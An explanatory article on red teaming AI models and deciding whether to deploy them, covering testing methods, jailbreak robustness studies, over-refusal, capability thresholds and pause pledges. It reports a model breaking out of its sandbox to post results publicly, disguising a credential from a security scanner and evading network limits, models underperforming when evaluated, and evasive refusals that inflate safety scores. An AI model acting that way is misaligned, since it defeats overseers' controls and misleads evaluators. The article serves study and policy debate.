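# Red teaming and the decision to deploy AI systems that are not fully understood

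## What is not understood about these systems, and what a red team does

Red teaming is a structured search for a system's failures by people or programs that act as adversaries or hostile users. Artificial intelligence (AI) developers use it mainly on general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Hospitals, public agencies, armed forces and security services now use systems built on these models, although neither they nor the developers can fully explain or predict how the systems behave. Red teaming is the most common response to that problem. People disagree about how much it can justify, and much of the disagreement stems from the question of what exactly remains unknown.

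### Why nobody can check a trained model like ordinary software

Ordinary software follows instructions that a programmer wrote. A payroll program, for example, has a specification, a document that states the correct output for each kind of input, such as the tax due on a given salary. A tester runs the program and compares its output with the specification. Where the two differ, the tester looks for the faulty line of code. This work is tedious and never complete, but the tester can read both the specification and the code.

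Language models are different because developers do not write their behaviour. Developers choose a mathematical objective, and training adjusts the model's numerical parameters until it scores well. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence that drew on more than 100 experts, gives the standard example of a developer who trains a model to predict the next word of a text but wants a product that gives accurate and helpful information. The two aims only partly overlap. Developers then add safety training, which may not carry over to every input. Researchers have got past it by writing in a language that was rare in the training data, or by putting a harmful request in the past tense.

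Developers publish documents about how their models should behave. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) mentions several that OpenAI uses. But after a round of testing, the company still has to decide whether a given output breaks a policy, and sometimes finds that no policy covers it. A specification for payroll software leaves such questions open less often.

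The number of possible inputs also has no practical limit. A hundred-word prompt from a vocabulary of ten thousand words can take 10^400 forms, and even if nearly all are gibberish, no test could cover the rest. The European Union's AI Act, quoted in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025), defines a general-purpose model partly by its competence at "a wide range of distinct tasks" and by the variety of systems that others can build it into. Nobody could write down the right answer for each of those tasks in advance.

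A language model can give different outputs for the same input because it usually picks each next word partly by chance. A request it refused once may therefore get a harmful answer on the second try. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early exercise at the AI developer Anthropic that made use of this. The interface showed the tester two answers at every turn, which gave twice as many chances to catch a bad one.

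Looking inside the model helps only a little. What it has learned is spread across billions or trillions of parameters, and researchers often cannot trace how a particular input led to a particular output. Bengio and colleagues warn that methods for reading the internals, known as interpretability, need major simplifying assumptions and can mislead. Most customers cannot use these methods because they have no access to the parameters. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026) raises this difficulty for police forces that use commercial models over the internet. A force can ask the model for its reasons and will get a fluent, step-by-step account, but the same paper cites evidence that such accounts can be rationalisations, both in experiments and in ordinary use of commercial models.

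In mature safety-critical industries, engineers often have to show that a system meets a numerical reliability threshold. Bengio and colleagues find that computer scientists cannot yet give this kind of robust assurance that an AI system will avoid specific harmful behaviours.

### Abilities, failures and conditions of use

It helps to separate three sources of doubt, because a test that settles one of them may leave the others where they were.

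Developers may not know everything a model can do. Training does not produce a list of the skills a model has acquired, and people find some of them by trying the model out. OpenAI's red teamers discovered that GPT-4 could encrypt and decrypt text in schemes such as Base64, and the company then built further tests of that ability. This uncertainty matters more when the ability is dangerous. In 2025 several companies could not rule out that their new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, and they released the models with additional safeguards (measures meant to prevent harmful behaviour or limit its effects). Bengio and colleagues add that models in experiments sometimes perform worse when they are being evaluated than at other times, so a low score does not prove that a model lacks an ability.

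Failures are a separate matter from ability, since a model may be able to do something but rarely do it, or do it at the wrong moment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes ability from propensity, because proof that a system can complete a task is little help in predicting when it will attempt the task or how reliably it will succeed. Some failures are ones nobody thought to look for, as when GPT-4o, a model that converses aloud, occasionally answered outside testers in an imitation of their own voices.

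The conditions of use are often unknown too. A developer tests a model with certain tools, permissions and users in mind, and a customer then connects it to a patient database or changes its tone. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which language models, after extra training to sound warm or empathetic, became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as offering unsafe medical advice. Their scores stayed similar on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test inputs run and scored the same way on every system. The first edition of the same survey had already concluded that technical assessments often miss hazards because test conditions differ from the real world. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a reply from the field of system safety, found this unsurprising because technical measures are not designed to deal with context.

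More testing of the bare model reduces uncertainty about its abilities fairly directly, and uncertainty about its failures more slowly. It does little to reduce uncertainty about conditions of use, which the customer partly controls and which can change after the test. Residual uncertainty, which is what remains after testing and fixing, therefore tends to include a good deal of uncertainty about conditions of use.

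### From war games to language models

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the "red" in "red team" to the Prussian army, which in 1812 adopted a tabletop war game with blue pieces for its own forces and red ones for the enemy. The term itself is American. According to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), the US military used it as early as the 1960s for a group that modelled the Soviet Union's behaviour while a blue team represented the United States. Computer security adopted the idea in the 1980s, when the US National Security Agency had independent evaluators act as attackers against classified systems.

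Red teaming of language models followed in 2022, when Anthropic recruited 324 crowdworkers to attack its chat models. It released the resulting 38,961 attacks for others to study, a far larger collection than any similar one then available. The same year, OpenAI brought in outside experts to test DALL-E 2, which makes images from text.

Soon after, on October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). It defined AI red teaming as a "structured testing effort" to find an AI system's weaknesses, often in a controlled environment and together with the developer. The order also directed companies to share results of red-team safety tests with the federal government, according to the National Law Review's *The Impact of AI Executive Order's Revocation Remains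 Uncertain*. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, through the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025).

The executive order is no longer in force, but its definition of red teaming is still used, and a working definition that Majumdar and colleagues gave in 2025 follows it closely. The definition is loose. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy observed in *AI Hacking in the White House's Executive Order* that security specialists usually mean emulating an attacker, whereas the order's testing did not have to be adversarial. OpenAI's definition, in its *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI*, refers to "a structured process for probing AI systems and products" and also requires no adversary. Under either definition, a developer could truthfully report red teaming even if nobody had played an attacker, so readers of such a report have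 reason to ask what the exercise consisted of.

### One exercise, step by step

Anthropic's 2022 red-teaming exercise is old and used models that are small by present standards, but few developers have described one in such detail. OpenAI's account of its own campaigns covers the steps that Anthropic's exercise skipped or simplified.

A campaign begins with a threat model, a statement of the risks testers should look for. Ahmad and colleagues phrase it as the question "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" OpenAI gave priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity and power-seeking behaviour for GPT-4, and to misinformation and bias for the image generator DALL-E 3. Anthropic gave its workers much looser instructions. It told them to get the assistant to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things", gave a few sample topics, and let each worker decide what counted as harmful.

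Developers should then choose testers who suit the threat model. Anthropic's crowdworkers were cheap and numerous, but about 50 of them produced roughly 80% of the attacks, and the company did not know whether a worker who asked for bomb-making instructions could tell good instructions from bad. OpenAI prefers specialists for such questions. It has also worked with two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, on attacking its safeguards against biological misuse.

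Testers who get an early model without safeguards learn about its raw abilities, but their findings may not hold for the product. To see the protection users will get, they have to test the finished product, with its filters and account monitoring, and by then users have the product too. Ahmad and colleagues list two intermediate levels of access and do not recommend any one level for every case. Anthropic's workers used a chat window and did not know which model was answering.

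Each Anthropic worker held sets of five conversations, mostly of one to four turns, and at every turn picked the more harmful of two answers. Because the company paid by the set, some workers found a template ("tell me an insulting term for X that starts with a Y") and ran through variations of it. Feffer and colleagues reviewed six published exercises, including this one, and found that when time was short, testers similarly returned to the areas where harmful output came easily and left harder ones untouched. Programs can attack on a much larger scale, but OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) acknowledges that automated attackers have tended to repeat known tricks or invent new ones that fail. To address this, the company trained the attacking model with a reward for attacks unlike its earlier ones.

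Scoring is probably the weakest part of red teaming. Red teams usually report an attack success rate, the share of adversarial attempts that produce the behaviour the testers sought, and someone has to judge which attempts succeeded. Anthropic's workers rated their own success from 0 to 4. When three reviewers also rated 1,000 of the transcripts, agreement among the reviewers and the attacker was 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement. Reducing the scale to yes or no and leaving out the attacker's rating raised it only to 0.55.

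Software has since taken over much of the judging, but it has not settled the matter. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 papers on red teaming and found that only five had developed their own definition of harm. They then ran eight common automated evaluators on identical outputs. For the same 520 responses from one model, Llama-3, one evaluator reported an attack success rate of 1.9% and another 7.7%, while human labels gave 5.0%. Llama-3 looked safer than its predecessor, Llama-2, under the first evaluator and less safe under the second, while the human labels showed little difference between the models. Those labels came from one person, so they are only a reference point. Still, a decision-maker can learn very little from an attack success rate without knowing the rule used to score it.

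A red team's report should let someone else act on the findings. OpenAI asks its testers for the exact prompts and outputs, a category, a risk level and the reasoning behind it. The public sees less of this detail. Organisers published specific examples of harmful behaviour in only three of the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined.

Developers can fix a problem by retraining the model or changing what surrounds it. Anthropic used the workers' choices between pairs of answers to train a second model that scored answers for harmlessness. In one version, the system drafted sixteen answers and offered only the two that scored as least harmful. In another, the developers trained the chat model itself to earn high scores. OpenAI's testers found that users could obtain sexual images from DALL-E by asking for things that merely look like the forbidden content. The company strengthened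 its defences before release.

A retest shows whether the fix worked and whether it broke something else, and Majumdar and colleagues regard red teaming without this cycle of fixing and retesting as mere performance. Anthropic had the crowdworkers attack the improved models as well. Both versions were harder to break than the original by the harmlessness scores, although many harmful answers still got through. The version that chose among sixteen drafts was safer partly because it gave evasive replies. The company's own staff found that the retrained model would play a malevolent character when asked, a kind of attack missing from the dataset. The crowdworkers had also made no recorded attempt to get harmful computer code, though the models had been trained on code. Ganguli and colleagues concluded that the space of possible harms is "unknown and unbounded".

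### Benchmarks, penetration tests and audits

OpenAI often turns its testers' prompts into an automated benchmark that it can repeat on later models. This makes results comparable across models, but unlike a human tester, a benchmark cannot follow up a lead or adapt to a refusal. In Anthropic's earlier work with fixed prompts, instructing its models to be helpful, honest and harmless made them noticeably less toxic. The same instruction made no discernible difference against live attackers, perhaps because the fixed prompts were less adversarial than people in conversation.

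In a penetration test, security experts try to break into a particular computer system and report the vulnerabilities they find. Security red teaming starts with an adversary's aims and resources and maps the weaknesses that adversary could exploit. AI red teaming differs from both because the "attacker" may be an ordinary user, and the failure may not involve a break-in, as when a system gives bad medical advice.

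An audit checks a system or an organisation against criteria set beforehand and ends with a finding on whether it meets them. Red teaming has no such end point. Feffer and colleagues cite a warning from the older security literature that treating a red team's work as an audit may make people less willing to share what they know about vulnerabilities. The warning has some force for AI, where developers increasingly present red-teaming results to governments and customers as grounds for trust.

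### What the decision-maker can choose

Testing produces findings, and somebody then has to decide about deployment. For a developer the options are roughly these:

- Release the system to everyone, with or without added safeguards.
- Release it to some. In a staged release the developer opens the system to successively larger groups, with a review between stages.
- Release it with abilities removed, for instance by filtering material on biological threats out of the training data.
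- Delay, to test or repair further, at the risk of losing customers to a less cautious competitor.
- Withhold it altogether.
- Withdraw it after release. This disrupts whoever has come to depend on the system, and it hardly works once the developer has published the model's parameters, because others can copy and modify them.

A hospital or ministry has similar options on a smaller scale. It can adopt a system, try it in one department, switch off some functions, wait, decline it or stop using it.

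There are four competing views on how test results should affect that choice. The first is that developers should test, fix what they find and release in stages, because limited use reveals problems that laboratory tests will not. The second is that there should be capability thresholds and a safety case. Capability thresholds are levels of dangerous ability, fixed in advance, at which further use requires stated safeguards. A safety case is a written argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The third view, held by sceptics, is that such tests cannot support deployment in high-stakes settings, where a failure can deprive people of life, liberty, livelihood or security, or cannot be undone. Some of these sceptics repeat the charge by Feffer and colleagues that treating red teaming as a cure-all is "security theater". The fourth is that developers should not judge their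 own products, so outsiders should do the testing and a public authority should have power over release.

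## The case for testing, fixing and releasing in stages

OpenAI has argued for testing a system, fixing the problems found and widening access in stages, which it calls iterative deployment. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company used to expect artificial general intelligence, a system able to do all cognitive work at least as well as a person, to arrive in a sudden jump. At the time, it treated weak systems with more caution than their abilities called for, and initially held back GPT-2, an early language model. It now expects a long series of systems, each somewhat more useful than the last. If that is right, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". OpenAI had earlier said that society needs time to adjust to more capable AI, and that people can debate it more effectively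 once they have used it.

The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, thought OpenAI's document was strong given its assumptions, but disagreed with several of them. Much of OpenAI's approach depends on the assumption that progress is gradual, because what a developer learns from one model helps protect people from the next only if the two are not too different. OpenAI concedes that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

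### Failures that nobody thought to specify

Microsoft's red team came to a similar position through practice, having tested more than 100 products in over 80 operations by October 2024. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) argue that benchmarks measure harms somebody has already defined, so they do not help with harms that new abilities create. When newer models seemed more persuasive than older chatbots, the team connected one to speech software and built a working demonstration of an automated voice scam. The team has also posed as users in distress, such as someone recently bereaved, because a chatbot can hurt a person who is not attacking it.

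The argument also depends on the failures being fixable, and some are. In an AI product that processed video, Microsoft's testers found an outdated software component through which an attacker might have reached internal resources. The cause was known, so the engineers could remove the fault by updating the component. They also isolated it from the network.

Failures in the model itself are harder to repair. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that a tester who has elicited one harmful response usually does not know why the prompt worked, how often it would work again, or which other prompts would also work. Microsoft put its Phi-3 models through several rounds of attack and repair, which it calls break-fix cycles, and the team warns that a fix can introduce new risks.

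Supporters also point out that a system that would help a hospital diagnose earlier, or help a company find the holes in its own software, does no good while the developer holds it back. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on research into more than 30 leading systems, says that models can now write a detailed laboratory protocol in seconds, where a human expert needs several hours. The same ability could also help somebody make a weapon. OpenAI speaks of putting the benefits of AI into people's hands, but it does not estimate the lives or money that would be lost through a delay. Without some estimate, it is hard to tell how much risk the benefits would justify.

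Reed Albergotti of Semafor compares today's models with the aeroplanes of the 1920s, which gave people a new but dangerous way to travel. Flying became one of the safest forms of transport after decades of regulation and technical progress, and he argues that safety evaluations in general rely on knowledge of past mistakes. The comparison supports learning from use, but aviation also had regulators, who play no part in a developer's private cycle of testing and fixing. Albergotti also acknowledges that the comparison fails if critics are right that people could one day lose control of a very powerful model, because this would be the first technology whose makers could not safely learn from their mistakes.

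### One turn of the cycle

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a complete cycle of testing, fixing and release. The company gave a limited internal group monitored access to a model built to work alone for very long periods. The group soon saw behaviour that the company's existing evaluations had missed. Earlier models had stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way round it. In one case, it was told to post its results only to an internal messaging channel. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the sealed-off environment meant to contain it, and then posted the results on a public website. In another, it disguised a login credential so that a security scanner would not recognise it. OpenAI's controls mostly checked one action at a time, and each action could look acceptable by itself.

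OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new evaluations. It trained the model to retain its instructions during long sessions and added a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work until the user reviews it. OpenAI tested these changes by replaying a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged the actions they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access under continued monitoring and, after several weeks, had seen no serious circumvention.

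This is good evidence that limited use reveals what laboratory tests miss. It is weaker evidence that the fix worked, because OpenAI gave no numbers for the replay, graded the remaining failures itself and had only a few weeks of further use to go on. Some consequences also spread outside the company despite the limited access. OpenAI quickly took down the public posting, but outsiders had already copied the method into their own work. In this case, the method was a harmless way of training small models faster.

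A developer can repeat the cycle of testing, fixing and releasing each time it widens access, and learn something new at each stage. Before any real use, staff and invited specialists can look for dangerous abilities while the model is still fairly easy to change. OpenAI had outside testers do this with its o1 models in 2024. When the developer's own employees use the model, they give it long, real tasks and are not trying to make it fail.

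Trusted outsiders bring their own data, tools and purposes, and the developer still knows who they are and can end their access. If OpenAI considers a future system too risky for general use, its options include limiting access to trusted users and releasing only the tools the system has developed. In April 2026 Anthropic announced its Mythos model but did not release it publicly because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, the UK AI Security Institute got access to test the model and released its findings six days after the announcement.

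General release mainly increases the number of conversations. A failure that happens once in a million conversations will probably never appear among a few hundred employees, but it may appear every day in a popular product. General release also brings in attackers who want the harmful output and do not intend to report how they got it. The developer can still repair or withdraw the model, as OpenAI did with an update to GPT-4o in 2025, as long as the model runs only on computers the developer controls.

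### Whether safeguards have become harder to defeat

This approach is worth little unless developers can fix the problems they find. The best evidence on whether they can comes from attempts to defeat their safeguards with jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. A universal jailbreak works across many harmful requests, so an attacker can rely on it through a long project.

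The UK AI Security Institute measured how long its specialists needed to find a universal jailbreak for questions about biological misuse. It compared two leading systems released six months apart, between 2024 and 2025. The first took 10 minutes, because a publicly known weakness still worked. The second took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, and the team had to develop a new jailbreak.

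The figure needs some care. Xander Davies, the head of the red team, called time a "pretty rough" metric in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025). The Institute did not name the two systems or present one as the successor of the other, so some of the difference may be due to who developed them rather than when. This is quite plausible, since Davies reported that among the latest models from different companies, some took his team about 30 minutes to jailbreak and others about five hours. Biological misuse is also one of the most heavily defended topics. A model that took five hours to jailbreak on biology took about 10 minutes on other kinds of harmful request.

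The improvement is real for some products and topics, but the Institute's specialists still found a universal jailbreak in every system they tested. The answers these jailbreaks produced were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

The Institute found little sign that models become harder to fool simply by becoming more intelligent, as some researchers had hoped. In a public attack competition, scores on a standard test of ability accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in robustness. The Institute credits the progress to the companies' efforts, including extra safety training, separate programs that monitor conversations, and quicker discovery and repair of universal jailbreaks. This is encouraging for supporters of testing and fixing, since a company can decide to make more effort. But the companies made these changes at the same time, so the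 figures do not separate the benefit of repairing known failures from that of adding new layers of defence.

Strong defences may since have spread beyond biology. The Star reported that Davies and his team needed about six hours to get hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest chatbot, whereas the Institute had earlier described much more limited progress outside biology. But this is one figure for one product, and by then the Institute had found major gaps in every leading model it had tested. Davies said that the companies try to fix what his team finds and report back.

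### Four models under the same attacks

In July 2026 FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in California, published *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), which names the models it compares. The researchers collected 67 jailbreaking techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, and combined them into 1,500 attacks. Software assembled 1,000 at random, and one experienced red teamer designed the other 500. The full test set had 360 harmful requests, divided equally among five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. The researchers tried an attack on the full set only after it had passed two smaller rounds. They counted it as universal if it then succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in any one area.

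| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-designed attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The last two costs are statistical lower limits because the search found no universal jailbreaks in those cases. On these numbers, a universal jailbreak for Claude or GPT would cost at least 240 times as much to find as one for Grok, and at least 50 times as much as one for Gemini. An expert's judgement also made a large difference. On Grok, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal, compared with about 6% of random attacks.

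The dollar figures assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, so they are better for ranking the models than for estimating what a real criminal would pay. The counts of successful attacks are probably too low. Three automated evaluators judged the responses, and when the researchers compared their judgments with human labels on 600 examples, the evaluators had missed 23.6% of the successful attacks and counted 2.3% of the failed ones as successes.

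Rohin Shah, Google DeepMind's director of AGI safety and alignment, said that people should not read the result as a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety and security, because some jailbreaks are more severe than others. He has a point, since Timm and colleagues did not check whether the instructions they obtained were accurate or would have helped anyone do harm. But they had not offered a comprehensive assessment, and they tested all four models with the same requests and scoring. Differences in severity do not easily explain why two models had hundreds of universal jailbreaks and the other two had none.

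The clean results for Claude and GPT have a different limitation, which is that the researchers left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies. Such attacks cost more to run but can work better against strong defences. FAR.AI acknowledges in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that a clean result is "not a certificate of safety". The UK AI Security Institute's specialists did get past the safeguards on an OpenAI product in about six hours.

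The most useful evidence that fixing works may be that every weakness belonged to a known class of attack that other developers already used defences against. Timm and colleagues think the strongest safeguards came from more than a year of repeated improvement. FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, was until recently pessimistic about defending models against people intent on harm, according to *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He is now relatively optimistic that careful deployment can contain the worst misuse, partly because OpenAI's and Anthropic's current products performed well.

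### Fixes that do not last, and fixes that refuse too much

The same comparison shows that fixing weaknesses in one area can leave others unfixed. Ten of the expert's attacks were universal jailbreaks for biological requests on Grok 4.3, and none of them worked on its successor, Grok 4.5. But in the other four areas, the newer model had about as many universal jailbreaks as the older one, or more, so a buyer who heard only about biology would have wrongly thought the problem was solved.

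A problem fixed in one model can return in the next. FAR.AI tested whether models would try to persuade people to accept harmful ideas and shared the results with developers. Its update *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* credited this work with fixes that helped improve GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and expressed cautious optimism that each generation was becoming more robust than the last. A retest, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, showed further improvement in OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, but Gemini 3 Pro had lost the gain made by Gemini 2.5 Pro and almost never refused. A developer therefore has to rerun its old tests on every new model, including tests for problems it believes it has solved.

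Results remained uneven in later tests. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a comparison by Gray Swan, an AI safety company. One test hid malicious instructions in material that a model had to process. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, with attackers succeeding 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts, while an open model from Nvidia failed 94.3% of the time. An earlier Google model had done badly against FAR.AI's jailbreaks, a different kind of attack. Gray Swan also found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure.

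Fixing a model can also cause over-refusal, the refusal of legitimate requests. Developers can make a model score better on safety tests by having it refuse more, and part of the improvement in Anthropic's 2022 exercise came from evasive answers. FAR.AI's leaderboard counts only harmful compliance, so a model that refused every question about chemistry would get an excellent score on that subject. But a doctor treating a poisoning needs a straight answer about the poison, and a refusal could harm the patient.

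Scale AI's *Fortress* benchmark tries to measure both dangerous answers and refusals of harmless requests. It has more than 1,000 adversarial prompts about weapons, political violence and terrorism, and crime, each paired with a harmless counterpart. A model receives a separate score for each problem. Developers who publish only the score for dangerous answers leave out how often their safeguards block legitimate users.

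The UK AI Security Institute suggests that a topic with few innocent uses is easier to defend without getting in the way of legitimate work. Chemistry and explosives seem to be harder. When FAR.AI asked two specialists to review each of its more technical requests, they disagreed more often in those areas about whether a request was clearly harmful. Automated filters have to make the same distinction, usually without knowing who is asking. Monitoring can also disrupt legitimate work. OpenAI made the first version of its new monitor deliberately conservative and has since been adjusting it to reduce needless interruptions.

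### What a higher cost of attack is worth

Defenders have to close every gap because an attacker needs only one. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite theoretical and experimental work showing that if a language model has any chance of producing an output, some sufficiently long prompt will elicit it. Davies observed that his team's attacks had become more sophisticated each time the defences improved, and he thought that defending against dedicated adversaries was far from a solved problem.

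Microsoft's team accepts this and aims instead to make an attack cost more than the attacker would gain. It compares the problem to buffer overflows, a software flaw that caused great trouble in the early 2000s. Engineers never eliminated them, but better design and several layers of protection have largely brought them under control.

That reply is convincing for an attacker who wants money, since a fraudster has no reason to spend more than a fraud will bring in, but less so for someone who wants to kill a large number of people. Seven hours of expert work, or $14,000, would not stop a well-funded group. It might stop a person acting alone, and the UK AI Security Institute expects that a novice would need far longer than its specialists did. But once someone shares a jailbreak, others can use it with very little time or money until the developer fixes the vulnerability.

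Timm and colleagues warn that a terrorist refused by one model could try others until one helps. If an equally capable model with poor safeguards is available, one company's good safeguards therefore protect the public less than its test results suggest.

The UK AI Security Institute has a more modest defence of safeguards that attackers will eventually beat. Strong protection on the most capable and widely used systems can delay the point at which a dangerous ability becomes cheap and easy to obtain. The Institute calls this delay an "adaptation buffer", during which governments can prepare and people can put the beneficial uses to work. The buffer may be short. In the same publication, the Institute estimates that open models, whose parameters anyone can download, are between four and eight months behind the leading closed ones. Users can strip the safeguards from open models cheaply. If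 that lag continues, good safeguards on a leading model may provide only a few months' delay, although those months could be valuable to a health service or a software company that uses them well.

All of these measurements concern deliberate misuse. A hospital usually worries more that a system will give a wrong answer to an honest question, and how hard the system is to attack doesn't affect that risk. OpenAI's experience with its long-running model is closer to the hospital's problem, but it is a single case, reported by the company itself.

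The cycle also does not tell a developer when a system is ready for the next stage. Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, objected that the company's account of iterative deployment subtly favours releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). A developer that reasons this way could find and fix failures at every stage and still widen access without showing that the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI answers that its Preparedness Framework, a policy on severe risks, sets clear criteria for deployment. The decision to release then depends largely on criteria written before the results come in, and on whether the company keeps to them.

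## The case for fixed thresholds and written safety arguments

Some people think that a list of failures found and fixed does not by itself justify deploying a system. Suppose a red team reports 40 ways to make a system misbehave, and the developer fixes 38 of them. The system may be nearly sound, or it may have hundreds of other faults the testers had no time to find. The two remaining faults may be trivial or fatal. Nobody can tell from the count whether to deploy the system, and a company that already wants to release it will read 38 fixes as good news. On this view, the developer has to state before testing what it is trying to show and which results would stop the deployment.

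Capability thresholds and safety cases are the two main ways of deciding whether to deploy an AI system that is not fully understood. Thresholds determine which safeguards the system needs, and a safety case is a written argument that those safeguards, together with everything else around the system, are enough.

### How a test result leads to a required safeguard

In 2023, METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of company policies built on such thresholds. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* dates the first pilot to September of that year and counts twelve such policies since.

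*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that OpenAI's policy is to track an ability if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Three areas met those criteria: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Others, such as a model's ability to underperform deliberately in tests, did not yet meet them and went on a list for further research. OpenAI moved persuasion out of the framework and handles it through other policies.

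OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels for each area it tracks. A model at the High level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and it needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it. A model at the Critical level could open new routes to severe harm, and it also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it.

OpenAI staff first write a Capabilities Report on whether a model has crossed a threshold, then a Safeguards Report on the protections and how well they work. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of internal safety leaders, reads both and assesses the remaining risk. It can recommend deployment, more testing or stronger protections. The company's leadership may accept or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

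Red teaming can contribute to either report. Getting a model without safeguards to break into well-defended software provides evidence about its capability level, while getting the finished product to do the same for an ordinary user provides evidence about its safeguards. A typical list of failures would show both as successful attacks, although they call for different responses.

Thresholds require judgment. OpenAI's safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and people can disagree about what is sufficient. The thresholds also cover only the most severe dangers. A model well below the High level in every area can still misread a patient's record, so a hospital learns little from knowing that its supplier's model crossed no threshold.

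### When tests cannot rule out a danger

Tests for dangerous abilities often end without a clear answer, so a policy has to cover inconclusive results. A developer could require safeguards only if tests show that the model has the ability, or require them unless tests rule the ability out. The second rule shifts the burden of proof to whoever wants to go without safeguards, because an inconclusive result still requires them.

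Suppose 60 people without scientific training attempt a laboratory procedure that would be useful for making a biological weapon, half of them with a model's help. Ten of the 30 with help succeed, compared with seven of the 30 without it. The success rate is 10 percentage points higher with the model, but the groups are so small that the 95% confidence interval runs from about 13 points lower to about 33 points higher. The study therefore doesn't establish whether the model helps novices. Under the looser rule, which requires safeguards only if the model is shown to help, the developer may release it as it is. Under the "cannot rule out" rule, which requires them unless the study rules out such help, the developer must add safeguards or pay for a larger study.

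Several companies took the stricter course over biological weapons in 2025. By December, OpenAI was going further. Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose ‘High’ Risk*, reported that the company was assuming from the start that its new models could pose a high risk and strengthening them for defensive cybersecurity work.

The case for the stricter rule is growing stronger. Bengio and colleagues find that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. This could produce a misleadingly low score, which would satisfy the looser rule. Under the stricter rule, that score should count for little if the developer recognises that the test was unreliable.

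The "cannot rule out" rule also has limits. No finite test can completely rule out an ability, so the developer still has to decide how much confidence is enough. That depends on how much worse it would be to clear a dangerous model than to treat a harmless one as dangerous. If the developer treats every new model as High, the threshold no longer separates dangerous models from harmless ones, and safety depends entirely on the safeguards, which the rule requires but does not show to be effective.

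### Promises to pause

A threshold constrains a developer most when the developer also promises to stop if it cannot meet the requirements. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to stricter safeguards as its models' abilities became more dangerous, and to pausing development if those safeguards were inadequate.

Version 3.0 of the policy, in force since February 24, 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The policy now relies on risk reports and published safety roadmaps.

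The argument for the change is that if one careful company stops while its rivals continue, the public may face the same danger from less careful companies. But the new condition makes a pause least likely when the race is close, which is also when a company is most tempted to cut corners. The new pledge adds a judgement about rivals to the old one about safeguards, and a company can easily persuade itself that its rivals are catching up.

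OpenAI's framework has had a narrower exception since 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its requirements. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it does not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It also commits to staying more protective than the other developer. The public acknowledgement would at least let outsiders see when the company had used the exception.

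AI companies can sometimes pause work despite competition. According to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026), by the Chinese technology site IT之家, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after one of them got around its network restrictions in September 2026. But a company might find it much harder to stop for a year.

### The parts of a safety case

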